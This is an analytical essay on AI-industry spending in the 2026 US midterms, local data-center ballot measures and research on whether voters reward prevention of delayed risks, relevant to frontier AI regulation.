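The industry's most expensive general election defeat was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who took over her late brother Lindsey Graham's seat in July and lost it to the Democrat Annie Andrews. News reports differ widely on how much AI money supported her. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives the lowest figure, "over $2 million". Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* gives $4.5 million, citing a Newsweek analysis from before the vote.

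| Amount | Source | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| Over $2 million | Daily Caller News Foundation | American Mission only |
| $2.3 million | PaidForPolitics | American Mission only, filings to 11 November |
| Over $4.1 million | NDTV Profit | Leading the Future's network, with no closing date given |
| $4.5 million | Financial Express | All pro-AI groups, filings from before the election |
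| $4.8 million | Stan | American Mission and Building the Future |

The totals differ mostly because they include different committees. Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, entered the race in the final weeks. If American Mission spent $2.3 million and the two together spent $4.8 million, Building the Future must have spent about $2.5 million. Miller and colleagues attribute the whole $4.8 million to Building the Future, spent through two campaign arms, but the filings show that American Mission paid for almost half. The $4.1 million and $4.5 million figures are probably earlier or less complete counts of the same spending, so the best figure for the network is $4.8 million.

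It is harder to tell whether AI lost Graham the seat. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline", and a group supporting Democrats claimed in an advertisement that data centers were funding her. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, when he won the country by about 1.5. Democrats won the 2026 House vote by close to 13 points, a national swing of 14 or 15 points. The same swing in South Carolina would have left Graham 3 or 4 points ahead. She got 46.5% of the vote, so she lost by at most 7 points, which is up to about 10 points worse than if she had followed the national swing.

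That gap leaves some room for an effect of the attacks, but Democrats made comparable gains in other Republican states. South Carolina moved between 18 and 25 points towards them. The Bench puts James Talarico 25.5 points ahead of the 2024 result in his Texas Senate race and Adam Hamilton 21 points ahead in Kansas. Graham was also a newcomer who had been in office for about four months. The comparison makes South Carolina look less exceptional, but it doesn't prove that the technology industry's unpopularity played no part, because Talarico ran an advertisement about his opponent's donations from the industry.

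### Advertisements that leave out AI

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter control of large technology companies, keeps a library of advertisements paid for by AI super PACs. By August 2026 the library held over 175 advertisements for federal and state candidates. The project's researchers told Jenkins that most of these advertisements did not raise AI as a campaign issue.

The advertisements tell voters what each party's supporters already like to hear. One for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, praised her for "standing up to big pharma", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Leading the Future funded one that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and another that said McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks and found that Public First's committees also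 appeared to support or criticize Trump depending on the audience. The Gober advertisement came closest to AI policy when it mentioned his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and few candidates would want to be seen as supporting it. Public First's silence is more informative, because its position was popular and the group existed to promote it. Yet one of its committees introduced Carlos De La Cruz to Texans as "Trump endorsed" and "strong on border security", according to a newspaper article quoted in Off the Kuff's *The AI candidates for Congress*. The people spending this money presumably thought border security would win him more votes than AI safety, which fits AI's low place among voters' priorities.

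Politicians may have been the intended audience. A member of Congress who benefits from $1 million of advertising about the border knows who paid for it and what they want, even if no voter does. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a way of "sending a signal to other politicians" that Leading the Future will come after them if they write AI laws without the industry, or that Public First will help them if they write such laws. Both signals were visible in Bores's race. A legislator could conclude from it that an AI law attracts a great deal of money, and that the reward or punishment comes from donors rather than voters. Donors also have good reason to read the text of a law, including the fines.

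Candidates talked about technology more than the super PACs did. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026), published just before the vote, found "tech accountability" messages from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns in 136 races for Congress or governor. The researchers searched broadcast captions and the advertising libraries of Meta and Google for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", and reviewed each broadcast match. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Some candidates did warn about AI's dangers, and the search may have missed others, because none of the listed terms refers to AI safety, audits or incident reports.

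The count of 136 races doesn't show how often voters saw such messages, since one advertisement was enough for a race to be included. The group repeats an estimate that campaigns spent $60 million on them. Spending on political advertising in the midterms had passed $11 billion by late October, so that would be about 0.5% of the total. Even voters who saw several of these advertisements would have heard that a candidate's opponent was friends with rich technology companies, or that data centers raised their bills, but rarely anything about whether a developer should be fined for ignoring its own safety plan.

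### Three readings of the midterms

Supporters of AI regulation read the results as a mandate. Carson called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Representative Greg Casar of Texas described them as the early tremor of an AI earthquake. Supporters could also cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers at least a major factor. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the elections to Congress, since more people named other concerns. Their caution is more persuasive because their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which would have liked a mandate.

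The simplest alternative explanation is that voters wanted to punish the president's party. The New Arab reports that the result was widely seen as a rebuke over the Iran war and fuel prices. Democrats beat the public polls by a little more than four points, according to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026), and they gained in places where AI was not the main campaign issue. On this reading, Democrats who favored AI rules won because of their party rather than their position on AI.

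A third possibility is that voters were hostile to technology donors whatever those donors wanted. Musk spent roughly $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, who lost almost every statewide race. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm behind Leading the Future, gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Bores said that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Lasher went further, telling both AI camps in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either. If voters were rewarding that independence, money from Anthropic could hurt a candidate as much as money from OpenAI's president, even though Anthropic favors stricter rules.

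These readings can all be partly true, but they predict different results when other things are equal.

| Comparison between similar candidates | Mandate for AI rules | National swing | Hostility to technology donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who campaigned for AI rules and Democrats who did not | The first group does better | No difference | No difference, unless they attacked donors |
| Republicans who favored AI rules and other Republicans | The first group loses fewer votes | No difference | No difference, unless they took AI money |
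| Supporters of AI rules with and without AI money | No difference | No difference | Those with AI money do worse |

The evidence on Republicans is the easiest to find, and it favors a national swing as the explanation. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. A strong mandate for AI rules should have helped Public First's Republicans hold on better than Leading the Future's. But there were few close races, and nobody seems to have compared these candidates with similar Republicans who got no AI money. The backing could have narrowed their losses without changing who won.

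A national swing between parties can't explain the result when both candidates belong to the same party. Lasher's victory over Bores is consistent with voter hostility to technology donors, since no AI company spent heavily on Lasher, but Bloomberg's $10 million in support of him shows that Manhattan Democrats would accept a candidate backed by a billionaire. In a November race between two Democrats in Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres after Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent over $1 million against him. Gomez might also have lost because voters wanted someone new or further to the left. Both results are also compatible with a mandate for AI rules.

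A broader comparison would measure each Democrat's result against how the district voted in 2024. Tech Oversight Project found its messages in 74% of the Republican-held districts on the Democrats' list of main targets, so the other quarter or so could serve as a comparison group. If districts with the messages moved further towards Democrats than those without, that would count against a purely national explanation. The closest races for governor can't be compared this way because all of them had the messages. Even a clear difference between districts could reflect stronger candidates rather than the messages, since stronger campaigns may be quicker to adopt a message that tests well.

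An experiment could show whether voters care what an AI law enforces, which none of these comparisons would do. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups of voters different advertisements for the same candidate. One group would be told that she stood up to the AI companies, another that she wrote an AI safety law, and a third that she wrote a law with independent audits and fines of up to $3 million. A fourth group would see an advertisement about something else. If the audits and fines added nothing to her support, she would have little electoral reason to insist on them when the companies asked for an amendment. Campaigns already test messages before they pay to broadcast them, so their consultants may already have some of the answers.

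Members of Congress are acting on their own readings of what voters want. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. If he is right, the belief in a mandate could produce AI laws whether or not voters meant to give one. But a member who only fears looking like a friend of the industry can hold a hearing or introduce a bill with an appealing title. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, points out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, which gives the industry plenty of chances to bargain over the details.

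## Data centers, where the costs are local and immediate

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers, voting on the rules themselves rather than on politicians who had written them. People should find it easier to follow what a rule enforces for a data center than for a frontier model. They can see the building, they pay the electricity bill themselves, and a town can enforce a ban by refusing a permit, without proving that a company was careless. If public attention doesn't follow what the rules enforce here, it is unlikely to do so for rules on audits and incident reports.

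### What the 41 measures did

The side that wanted limits won 40 of the 41 votes. In 13 of those wins, voters rejected a proposal that favored data centers, so not every win created a new rule. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) describes the legal effect of each measure.

| Result of the vote | Measures | Of which in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | 3 |
| Partial ban | 12 | 8 |
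| Six-month moratorium | 3 | 0 |
| New zoning rules | 2 | 2 |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | 1 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal to rezone land, open a site or accept terms for a project | 6 | 5 |
| Non-binding opinion against data centers | 9 | 1 |
| Review requirement rejected | 1 | 0 |

Only 17 votes produced a ban, and 12 of those bans have exceptions, such as for smaller data centers. Nine votes had no binding effect. About half of the measures were in Ohio, so the national score depends heavily on that state.

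News stories often left out these differences. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is wrong about half the states, since Bonatesta's list shows that voters passed bans in only five. New Jersey's only measure was non-binding. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) counts every result but one as a ban or a halt to planned projects. Readers who learned about the votes from such stories couldn't have told which measures were bans and which were non-binding.

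The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government approves large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The industry's only win was over one of the mildest proposals on any ballot, though a single small town is weak evidence.

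The lopsided score also reflects where the votes took place. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 measures in September. Residents had started 31 of them, many of which targeted a particular project. A measure could qualify with few signatures. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, campaigners needed 212 valid signatures and collected 229. Across all the measures, 77% of voters voted against data centers, according to Mother Jones. In a statewide poll of Ohio adults, only 55% opposed building them in their own communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). No state held a statewide vote, which would have been a fairer test of general opinion.

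### Whether the legal effect mattered to voters

Nonbinding measures against data centers got about as much support as outright bans. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted against data centers on a nonbinding measure, as all seven in the state were. In Ohio, a full ban got 82% in Granville and a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts got 78% in Sunbury, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Piqua passed its ban by only 2 to 1. The towns and projects differ, so small gaps between the results aren't meaningful, but there is no sign that voters treated binding and nonbinding measures differently. Someone who doesn't want a data center nearby will probably vote against it whether or not the result is binding.

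Piqua's voters responded to a decision officials had already made. They recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data center for Meta a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

The people who organized the campaigns paid much closer attention to the text. In Grove City, near Columbus, a developer wanted the city to annex 310 acres for at least six warehouses of servers. In June the city council passed a one-year moratorium at residents' request. The residents soon realized that a pause would only delay the project, according to WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026). They worked with a lawyer on a permanent rule requiring voter approval for any development that takes up 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. In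 Mason, Michigan, opponents gathered 700 signatures against an ordinance regulating data centers because they thought it was too weak. The council repealed it instead of holding a vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

Edelman's point about who keeps watching after an announcement applies well to these neighbors, though he was writing mostly about businesses. Patricia Spillman, one of the Grove City organizers, has a family farm dating from 1861 across the street from the site, so when the council announced its moratorium, she had good reason to ask how long it would last.

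### The building or the technology

Nazzaro and Frazin report that 76% of voters in the 2026 exit poll said they would oppose a new data center in their community. The August survey in Talking Points Memo found 65% opposed, including majorities of Democrats (76%), independents (67%) and Republicans (52%). Respondents gave their reasons in their own words.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
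| Harm to the environment, such as water shortages | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Some observers think that people who object to data centers are really objecting to AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, along with rising energy prices and the "corruption" of "Big Tech oligarchs". If he is right, many of these votes were symbolic stands against AI or its owners. A CBS News exit poll found that voters' views on data centers were connected to their views on AI, as Steinhauser would expect.

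People cited the environment, quality of life or bills more often than distrust of AI. If the survey counted each person once, the first group outnumbered the second by 53 to 13, or about four to one. But people don't always give their real reasons, and it is more socially acceptable to object to noise than to admit disliking a billionaire.

The rules residents wrote are stronger evidence of what concerned them. Grove City's amendment mentions data centers only once, as an example of heavy industry, so it would also apply to a factory that used too much water. The wording may partly reflect legal caution, but people who wanted to make a statement about AI would presumably have named it. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban only on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic. The 25-megawatt limit common in Ohio is more ambiguous, because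 both opponents of AI and people worried only about the power grid could support it. WVXU's *Columbus could see ballot issue banning large data centers in 2027* (2026) explains that the limit allows the smaller data centers that banks and hospitals need but rules out the huge ones that companies build for AI.

The organizers' views vary. Angela Huffman, who campaigned for the ban in Upper Sandusky, says she doesn't oppose AI. Austin Baurichter of Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the Ohio measures, said he never wanted another shovelful of dirt moved for a data center anywhere in the world, but the first reason he gave was being able to drink water.

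Opposition near a proposed site therefore seems to be mainly material. National polls probably contain more of the symbolic kind, because most of the 76% can't have had a project near their homes. The question was hypothetical for them, so their general feelings about AI could influence their answers more.

### A ban against a better alternative

In a June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute tested how firm this opposition is. Voters chose between banning a local data center and letting it be built, and the ban was worded the same way each time. When the data center would be built under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When it came with mandatory safeguards covering safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and worker protection, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data center.

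Support for the ban fell by a third when the safeguards were offered as an alternative. The institute concludes that voters object to data centers without rules, not to data centers as such. That is possible, but the ban might have lost as much support to any alternative that sounded like a sensible compromise. The safeguards won over surprisingly many people, given that they don't cover water, noise or electricity bills, the objections people raise most often. Perhaps some opponents worry about AI more than they admit, as Steinhauser thinks. Others may have heard "mandatory safeguards" and assumed they would cover water too.

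The 38% who still wanted a ban were a larger share than the 21% who had preferred a ban on more powerful AI systems to safety standards. Safety rules seem to satisfy people better when they are worried about what AI might do than when they are worried about a data center near their homes, perhaps because safety tests don't reduce the noise from cooling fans.

To show that people were paying attention to the safeguards, the poll would have needed at least two more alternatives, a data center with voluntary safeguards and one whose owner paid for a new school. If the voluntary version had also cut support for the ban to 38%, people were almost certainly not responding to whether the safeguards were binding. If the school had done the same, they might not have been responding to safeguards at all. The industry has since begun something like the voluntary version. After the election, a trade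 group called Infrastructure for America announced a pledge, which WOWO describes as voluntary, on transparency, community investment and avoiding extra strain on local power and water. The pledge's effect on public opinion is not yet known.

### Sites and training runs

A local ban on data centers stops a certain kind of building in a certain place, but it doesn't limit how much computing power a developer uses elsewhere. It is therefore different from a compute limit, even though AI needs computing power and that power needs buildings. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns that votes against data centers create uncertainty for AI developers planning new sites.

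A town could ban every data center above 25 megawatts and still host the training of a model that Congress might want to regulate. If an AI chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a 25-megawatt data center could run about 18,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, roughly the speed of a good chip in 2023, they would together perform about 7 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over five months, and newer chips would reach it sooner.

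The ban would also stop buildings that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Data centers support all use of the internet, and over 4,500 were operating in the United States by June 2026, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Data Centers* (2026). A large one would exceed a 25-megawatt limit even if it only streamed films. A ban also does not require developers to test models, report incidents or allow audits.

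Companies that already have computing power can keep using it. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, which advises developers, says state law often protects projects that already have permits, and predicts that existing data centers will become more valuable because they will face less new competition. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require public approval for large tax breaks, but too late to affect the $15 billion site being built there for OpenAI and Oracle, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). Sunbury may have acted in time, since Amazon had not planned to start building its $2 billion data center there until 2028.

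It is not yet clear whether projects blocked by one town will move to another, since most of the bans are only weeks old. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* reports that developers were already increasingly choosing rural areas before the election. Its example is a 9-gigawatt project in Box Elder County, Utah, 360 times the size of the largest data center that Sunbury now allows. Resistance can spread too. Jackson Township, next to Grove City, also passed a year-long moratorium, and nearby Pleasant Township passed a permanent one. If enough places did this, new computing power would take longer and cost more to build, which would hold back training somewhat. National Law Review doubts that demand for computing power has changed.

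A wider ban would be harder to avoid. Rockefeller Institute (2026) lists moratorium bills in several states, including one in Maine on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, which the governor vetoed, and one in Minnesota that starts at 100 megawatts. These bills also define the data centers they cover by electricity use or give no size. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. That moratorium would come closest to a compute limit, but companies could still train larger models in existing data centers or build new data centers abroad.

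### Texas and Ohio

The campaign for governor of Texas was partly about whether the state had stopped issuing permits for data centers, as the governor said it would. Greg Abbott, the Republican incumbent, had predicted in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition to data centers grew in 2026, he announced that the state would issue no new permits for them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that the state was still issuing some, and the state then shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, won the election after repeatedly saying that the pause was "in name only".

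Nazzaro and Frazin, who report this story, add that Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also changed his position and lost his Senate race. If voters rewarded politicians just for taking a position, Abbott's announcement should have protected him. Hinojosa may have persuaded people that it was empty, or voters angry about data centers may not have believed a man who had welcomed the centers a year before. Democrats also gained almost everywhere in November, so neither explanation may be needed.

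In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican Jon Husted "the face of data centers". Husted had voted for tax breaks for data center developers, so the slogan referred to a real decision about public money, but voters could respond to it without knowing about his vote. Brown won 50% to 45.1%. Earlier in the year, the Republicans' Senate committee had warned that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

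Amy Acton, the Democrat who won the race for governor of Ohio, took a more careful position. In July she called for a moratorium on new data centers unless they met a handful of conditions, according to Ingles's *Democrat running for Ohio governor calls for conditional moratorium* (2026). This works more like licensing than a ban, because a developer that meets the conditions may build, and how strict it is depends on those conditions. Baurichter calls the word "conditional" "political doublespeak" and wants a full pause of at least twelve months, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

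### What the winners have done since

Three days after the election, Acton repeated her position in a television interview, saying Ohio was "open for business, but we're not for sale" (quoted in K99.1 FM, *Governor-elect Dr. Amy Acton speaks on plans for Ohio following election win*, 2026). She takes office on 11 January 2027. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. Baurichter estimates that it has about 150,000, and it will now need over 459,000 because so many people voted in November.

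Hinojosa plans to pause new data center projects in Texas until residents have better protection. She also wants more community input, union labor on construction sites and an end to tax subsidies. WTAM's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026) reports that the pause would last until the legislature meets in January. She takes office that same month, so the pause would be short and stop very little. Any lasting rules would have to come from the legislature, where Democrats won only the House.

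In Arizona, Attorney General Kris Mayes and other Democrats said they would take up a moratorium in January. Organized interests seem to have moved faster. In 2025 the state decided to suspend its tax breaks for data centers for three years, but officials approved 107 applications for the tax breaks before the suspension began, according to Mayes. Boan, in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*, also quotes John Kavanagh, who will lead the state Senate's Republicans and expects the Democrats' efforts to "probably make no difference", partly because of how the governor's moratorium was worded.

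The new senators have less power over data centers, because states and towns issue the permits. Brown and his colleagues could vote on a national moratorium or federal tax breaks, but they don't seem to have announced anything as specific as the governors' plans.

New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to sign an order on her first day that pauses new large data centers until the state has rules for them. When four Democratic legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December it had wide support in their party, including from Nathan Small, who had helped negotiate the provision that cleared the way for Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre complex for Oracle and OpenAI. Small says he changed his mind after hearing from constituents about electricity prices and water. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for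 2027 session* (2026) reports that one of the original four, Micaela Lara Cadena, thinks the newer supporters are "co-opting" the moratorium and will weaken the rules that follow it. Lawmakers are discussing an 18-month pause but haven't settled its length or whether data centers will have to pay their own energy costs afterwards.

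## Risks whose consequences are delayed

Frontier AI laws deal largely with delayed risks, whose main harm would come well after the decision that could prevent it. Nobody can quickly check whether a rule against AI-assisted biological weapons works, because the attack it is meant to prevent may be decades off or may never come. People who live near a new data center, by contrast, find out soon after it opens whether the town's noise limit works. If voters care less about delayed harm, or can't tell whether anyone is preventing it, a symbolic rule may serve politicians as well as an enforceable one.

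### Why delay might favor symbolic rules

The argument starts from the premise that safety rules impose burdens now and bring benefits later. A developer that must hire an outside auditor pays this year, but the disaster that the audit helps prevent might have been ten years away. The governor who signed the law hears the company's complaints before the next election, while a successor gets any credit for a safe decade. An announcement, by contrast, takes almost no money or effort and earns credit the same day.

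Successful prevention also looks like nothing happening, so voters can't easily learn whether a rule works until the harm arrives. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year without a rule and a 1% chance with a rule that works. A voter starts out thinking it equally likely that a new rule works and that it does nothing. After five years without a disaster, the probability she should give to the rule working is:

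0.99⁵ / (0.99⁵ + 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.51

She has learned almost nothing from five years without a disaster. If the yearly chances were 20% and 10%, the same five years would raise her estimate to 64%. People therefore learn little from experience about the rarest disasters, which laws like SB 53 mainly address.

This explains why voters might neglect prevention, but not why anyone would want a symbolic rule. A voter who never thinks about the 2030s has no reason to reward an announcement about them. The argument must also assume, as Edelman did, that some people are worried today and want to hear that someone is dealing with the danger.

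The point about costs applies less to AI than to pensions or climate change. Voters would pay a carbon tax themselves, but a handful of companies would pay for AI audits, and voters would feel the cost only indirectly, if at all. The companies would feel it immediately, though, and they can spend money on elections.

### Relief after a disaster and preparation before it

Natural disasters are a good test of whether voters reward prevention, because governments spend money both before and after them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines county results from the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal records of what each county received for disaster relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and firefighter training. The paper also uses a separate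 database of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires.

Their main equation, slightly simplified, was:

incumbent party's vote share = a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national changes such as a recession. The equation then shows whether the president's party did better in a county when the county had received more money than usual. Spending enters as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before.

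Voters rewarded relief spending. The estimate of b was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra calculated that the party gained one vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Preparedness was still worth the money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. Over all future cycles the total came to about $15, assuming a 4% interest rate and that the investments lose 6% of their effectiveness a year. Going by the standard error, the saving in one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from $1.60 to $13, so even the low figure exceeds the dollar spent. These figures are averages, and the next project would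 probably save less than the ones already built.

The federal government spent more on what won votes. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party also got more relief, but not more preparedness spending, which suggests that politicians knew relief was the spending worth sending to their supporters.

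Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest that voters may ignore disaster preparedness less because its benefits come late than because it doesn't pay individuals directly. Voters rewarded relief spending only when it consisted of direct payments to individuals. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes, though people benefited from it about as quickly. Nearly all preparedness spending, such as building a dam, also goes to shared needs. AI safety rules don't pay individuals either, so they might win few votes even if they prevented harm within the year.

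Healy and Malhotra also tested for shortsightedness and found little sign of it, because spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over the three years before. This is good evidence about how far back voters remember, but much weaker evidence about how far ahead they look, since most of the benefit of a dam finished the week before an election still comes years later.

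Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished officials for severe weather damage but responded far more strongly to how the officials acted. This makes it hard to attribute voters' neglect of preparedness to general inattention.

This evidence shows that prevention wins politicians few votes, which leaves them fairly free to do it well, badly or in name only. It doesn't show that voters prefer symbolic policies, because the relief payments they reward are material benefits.

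### What people choose when a survey asks

Voters fail to reward preparedness in elections, but when a survey gives them the choice, they would apparently spend far more on it than their government does. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave about 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino calculate that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness got roughly 3% of the total. AI rules likewise have high support but low salience.

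Part of the remaining reluctance comes from not knowing how well preparedness works. Some respondents read that the government could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion by investing more in preparedness. They allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than people who hadn't read this, who allocated $44 million on average. The increase was similar across party lines but small relative to the claimed savings. In another question, over 30% of respondents opposed or were indifferent to a local dam that would cost $2 million and prevent $20 million of damage.

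Bechtel and Mannino measured people's experience of disasters by asking them and by matching their counties to records of injuries and economic damage. Neither measure reliably predicted how much people wanted to spend on preparedness. This counts somewhat against the idea that voters can learn once the harm arrives. Someone who has lived through a flood knows floods happen, but may have learned little about whether a dam would have been better than the relief payment. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, and people who stay in places that flood may differ from those who leave.

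### Impatience or doubt

A person may undervalue a distant benefit because she is impatient or because she doubts she will get it. Suppose a policy is meant to provide a benefit worth 100 in ten years. If she discounts the future by 5% a year, the benefit is worth 100 / 1.05¹⁰, or 61.4, to her today. If she also sees only a 50% chance that the government will deliver it, the value falls to 30.7.

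| Yearly discount | Chance of delivery | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 61.4 |
| 5% | 90% | 55.3 |
| 0% | 50% | 50.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 30.7 |

A researcher who saw only the 30.7 and ignored doubt about delivery would conclude that the person discounts by about 12.5% a year, two and a half times her real rate. The mistake would matter for policy because governments can make their promises more credible but can't do much about people's patience. If the policy costs her 52 today, raising the chance of delivery from 50% to 90% would win her over, but making her perfectly patient with the chance still at 50% would not.

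Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, concluded from a survey experiment that the public's bias towards the present comes largely from uncertainty about the long term. In the experiment, described in *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), 1,067 American adults read in February 2008 about a reform to Social Security, the public pension system. The reform would raise taxes and cut benefits a little now to avoid larger tax increases and cuts later. Each respondent was randomly assigned to read that, without the reform, the trouble would come in 5, 10 or 40 years.

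Support fell as the benefits moved further into the future. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.10 higher when the problem was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away, a gap about as large as the one associated with having a college degree. Jacobs and Matthews also varied the size of the benefits, so that in some versions people who waited longer got proportionally more, but this had no detectable effect on support.

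The evidence that doubt plays a role comes mainly from a question about whether the government wastes taxpayers' money. Among people who said it wastes a lot, willingness to pay for the reform was 18 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when the benefits were 40 years away instead of 5. Among the rest, timing had no detectable effect, though nearly all of these more trusting people still said that the government wastes some of the money.

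This result calls for caution because the experiment randomized dates but not trust, and people who trust the government may differ in other ways. Jacobs and Matthews also tried three trust questions, and only the one about waste produced the result, most clearly when the survey asked about willingness to pay and gave no reassurance that the plan would succeed. The effect of that reassurance is also unclear. In the 2008 analysis, telling people that experts thought the plan would work barely changed their confidence in it, but Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that a similar message significantly reduced the effect of timing.

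The follow-up studies come closer to testing whether support depends on credible delivery. Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment when the law would put the money in a trust fund for that purpose. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. Both results suggest that people want some assurance that a later government can't quietly drop the policy.

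Bechtel and Mannino found nearly the opposite pattern. In their survey, more patient people wanted more preparedness, while trust in government made no clear difference. Differences between the two questions may partly explain this. Under the Social Security reform, people would pay now for a later promise, whereas the $100 million was already available to spend, and relief also depends on the government keeping its word. The measure of patience may also have contributed. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out that standard questions tend to mix dislike of waiting with dislike of risk, so some respondents who seemed impatient may instead have doubted that the later reward would come.

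If doubt matters for AI rules too, reducing it through credible enforcement should raise support for them. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults said that industry-drafted regulations are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% said mainly to protect the public. A fine or an independent inspector could make companies more likely to obey a rule. Neither would help if the required tests can't detect the danger, so enforcement can't guarantee that a rule will deliver the promised protection.

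A convincing symbol could also reduce doubt. The example above depends on how likely the voter thinks delivery is, and a signing ceremony might raise that estimate as much as an inspector would. The theory therefore predicts that people will value enforcement if they know about it, but not that they will check whether rules are enforced.

### Concern for the future and a danger without a date

In the German survey by König and colleagues, concern for future generations predicted support for both soft and hard AI rules better than anything else they measured, including views on the free market. It even predicted support for rules on transparency, which have little to do with the climate. König and colleagues conclude that people think AI could harm society in the long run.

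Their measure makes that conclusion less certain. It came from a set of questions about the environment, and the one that counted most was about the living conditions of future generations. People who score high may care about the distant future, or they may just tend to favor regulation. König and colleagues recommend repeating the study with questions that don't mention the environment. The average score was 4.1 out of 5, so the result mostly compares a minority who care less about the future with everyone else.

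The German survey found little evidence that doubts about government make people less supportive of AI rules. Trust in the government and parliament had no clear relationship with support for hard or soft rules. People who thought politicians competent to regulate AI were more likely to expect hard rules to work, but no more likely to want them. They were, however, more supportive of soft rules. The survey may have found little effect of doubt because hardly anyone had a specific promise in mind, whereas the Social Security experiment described one.

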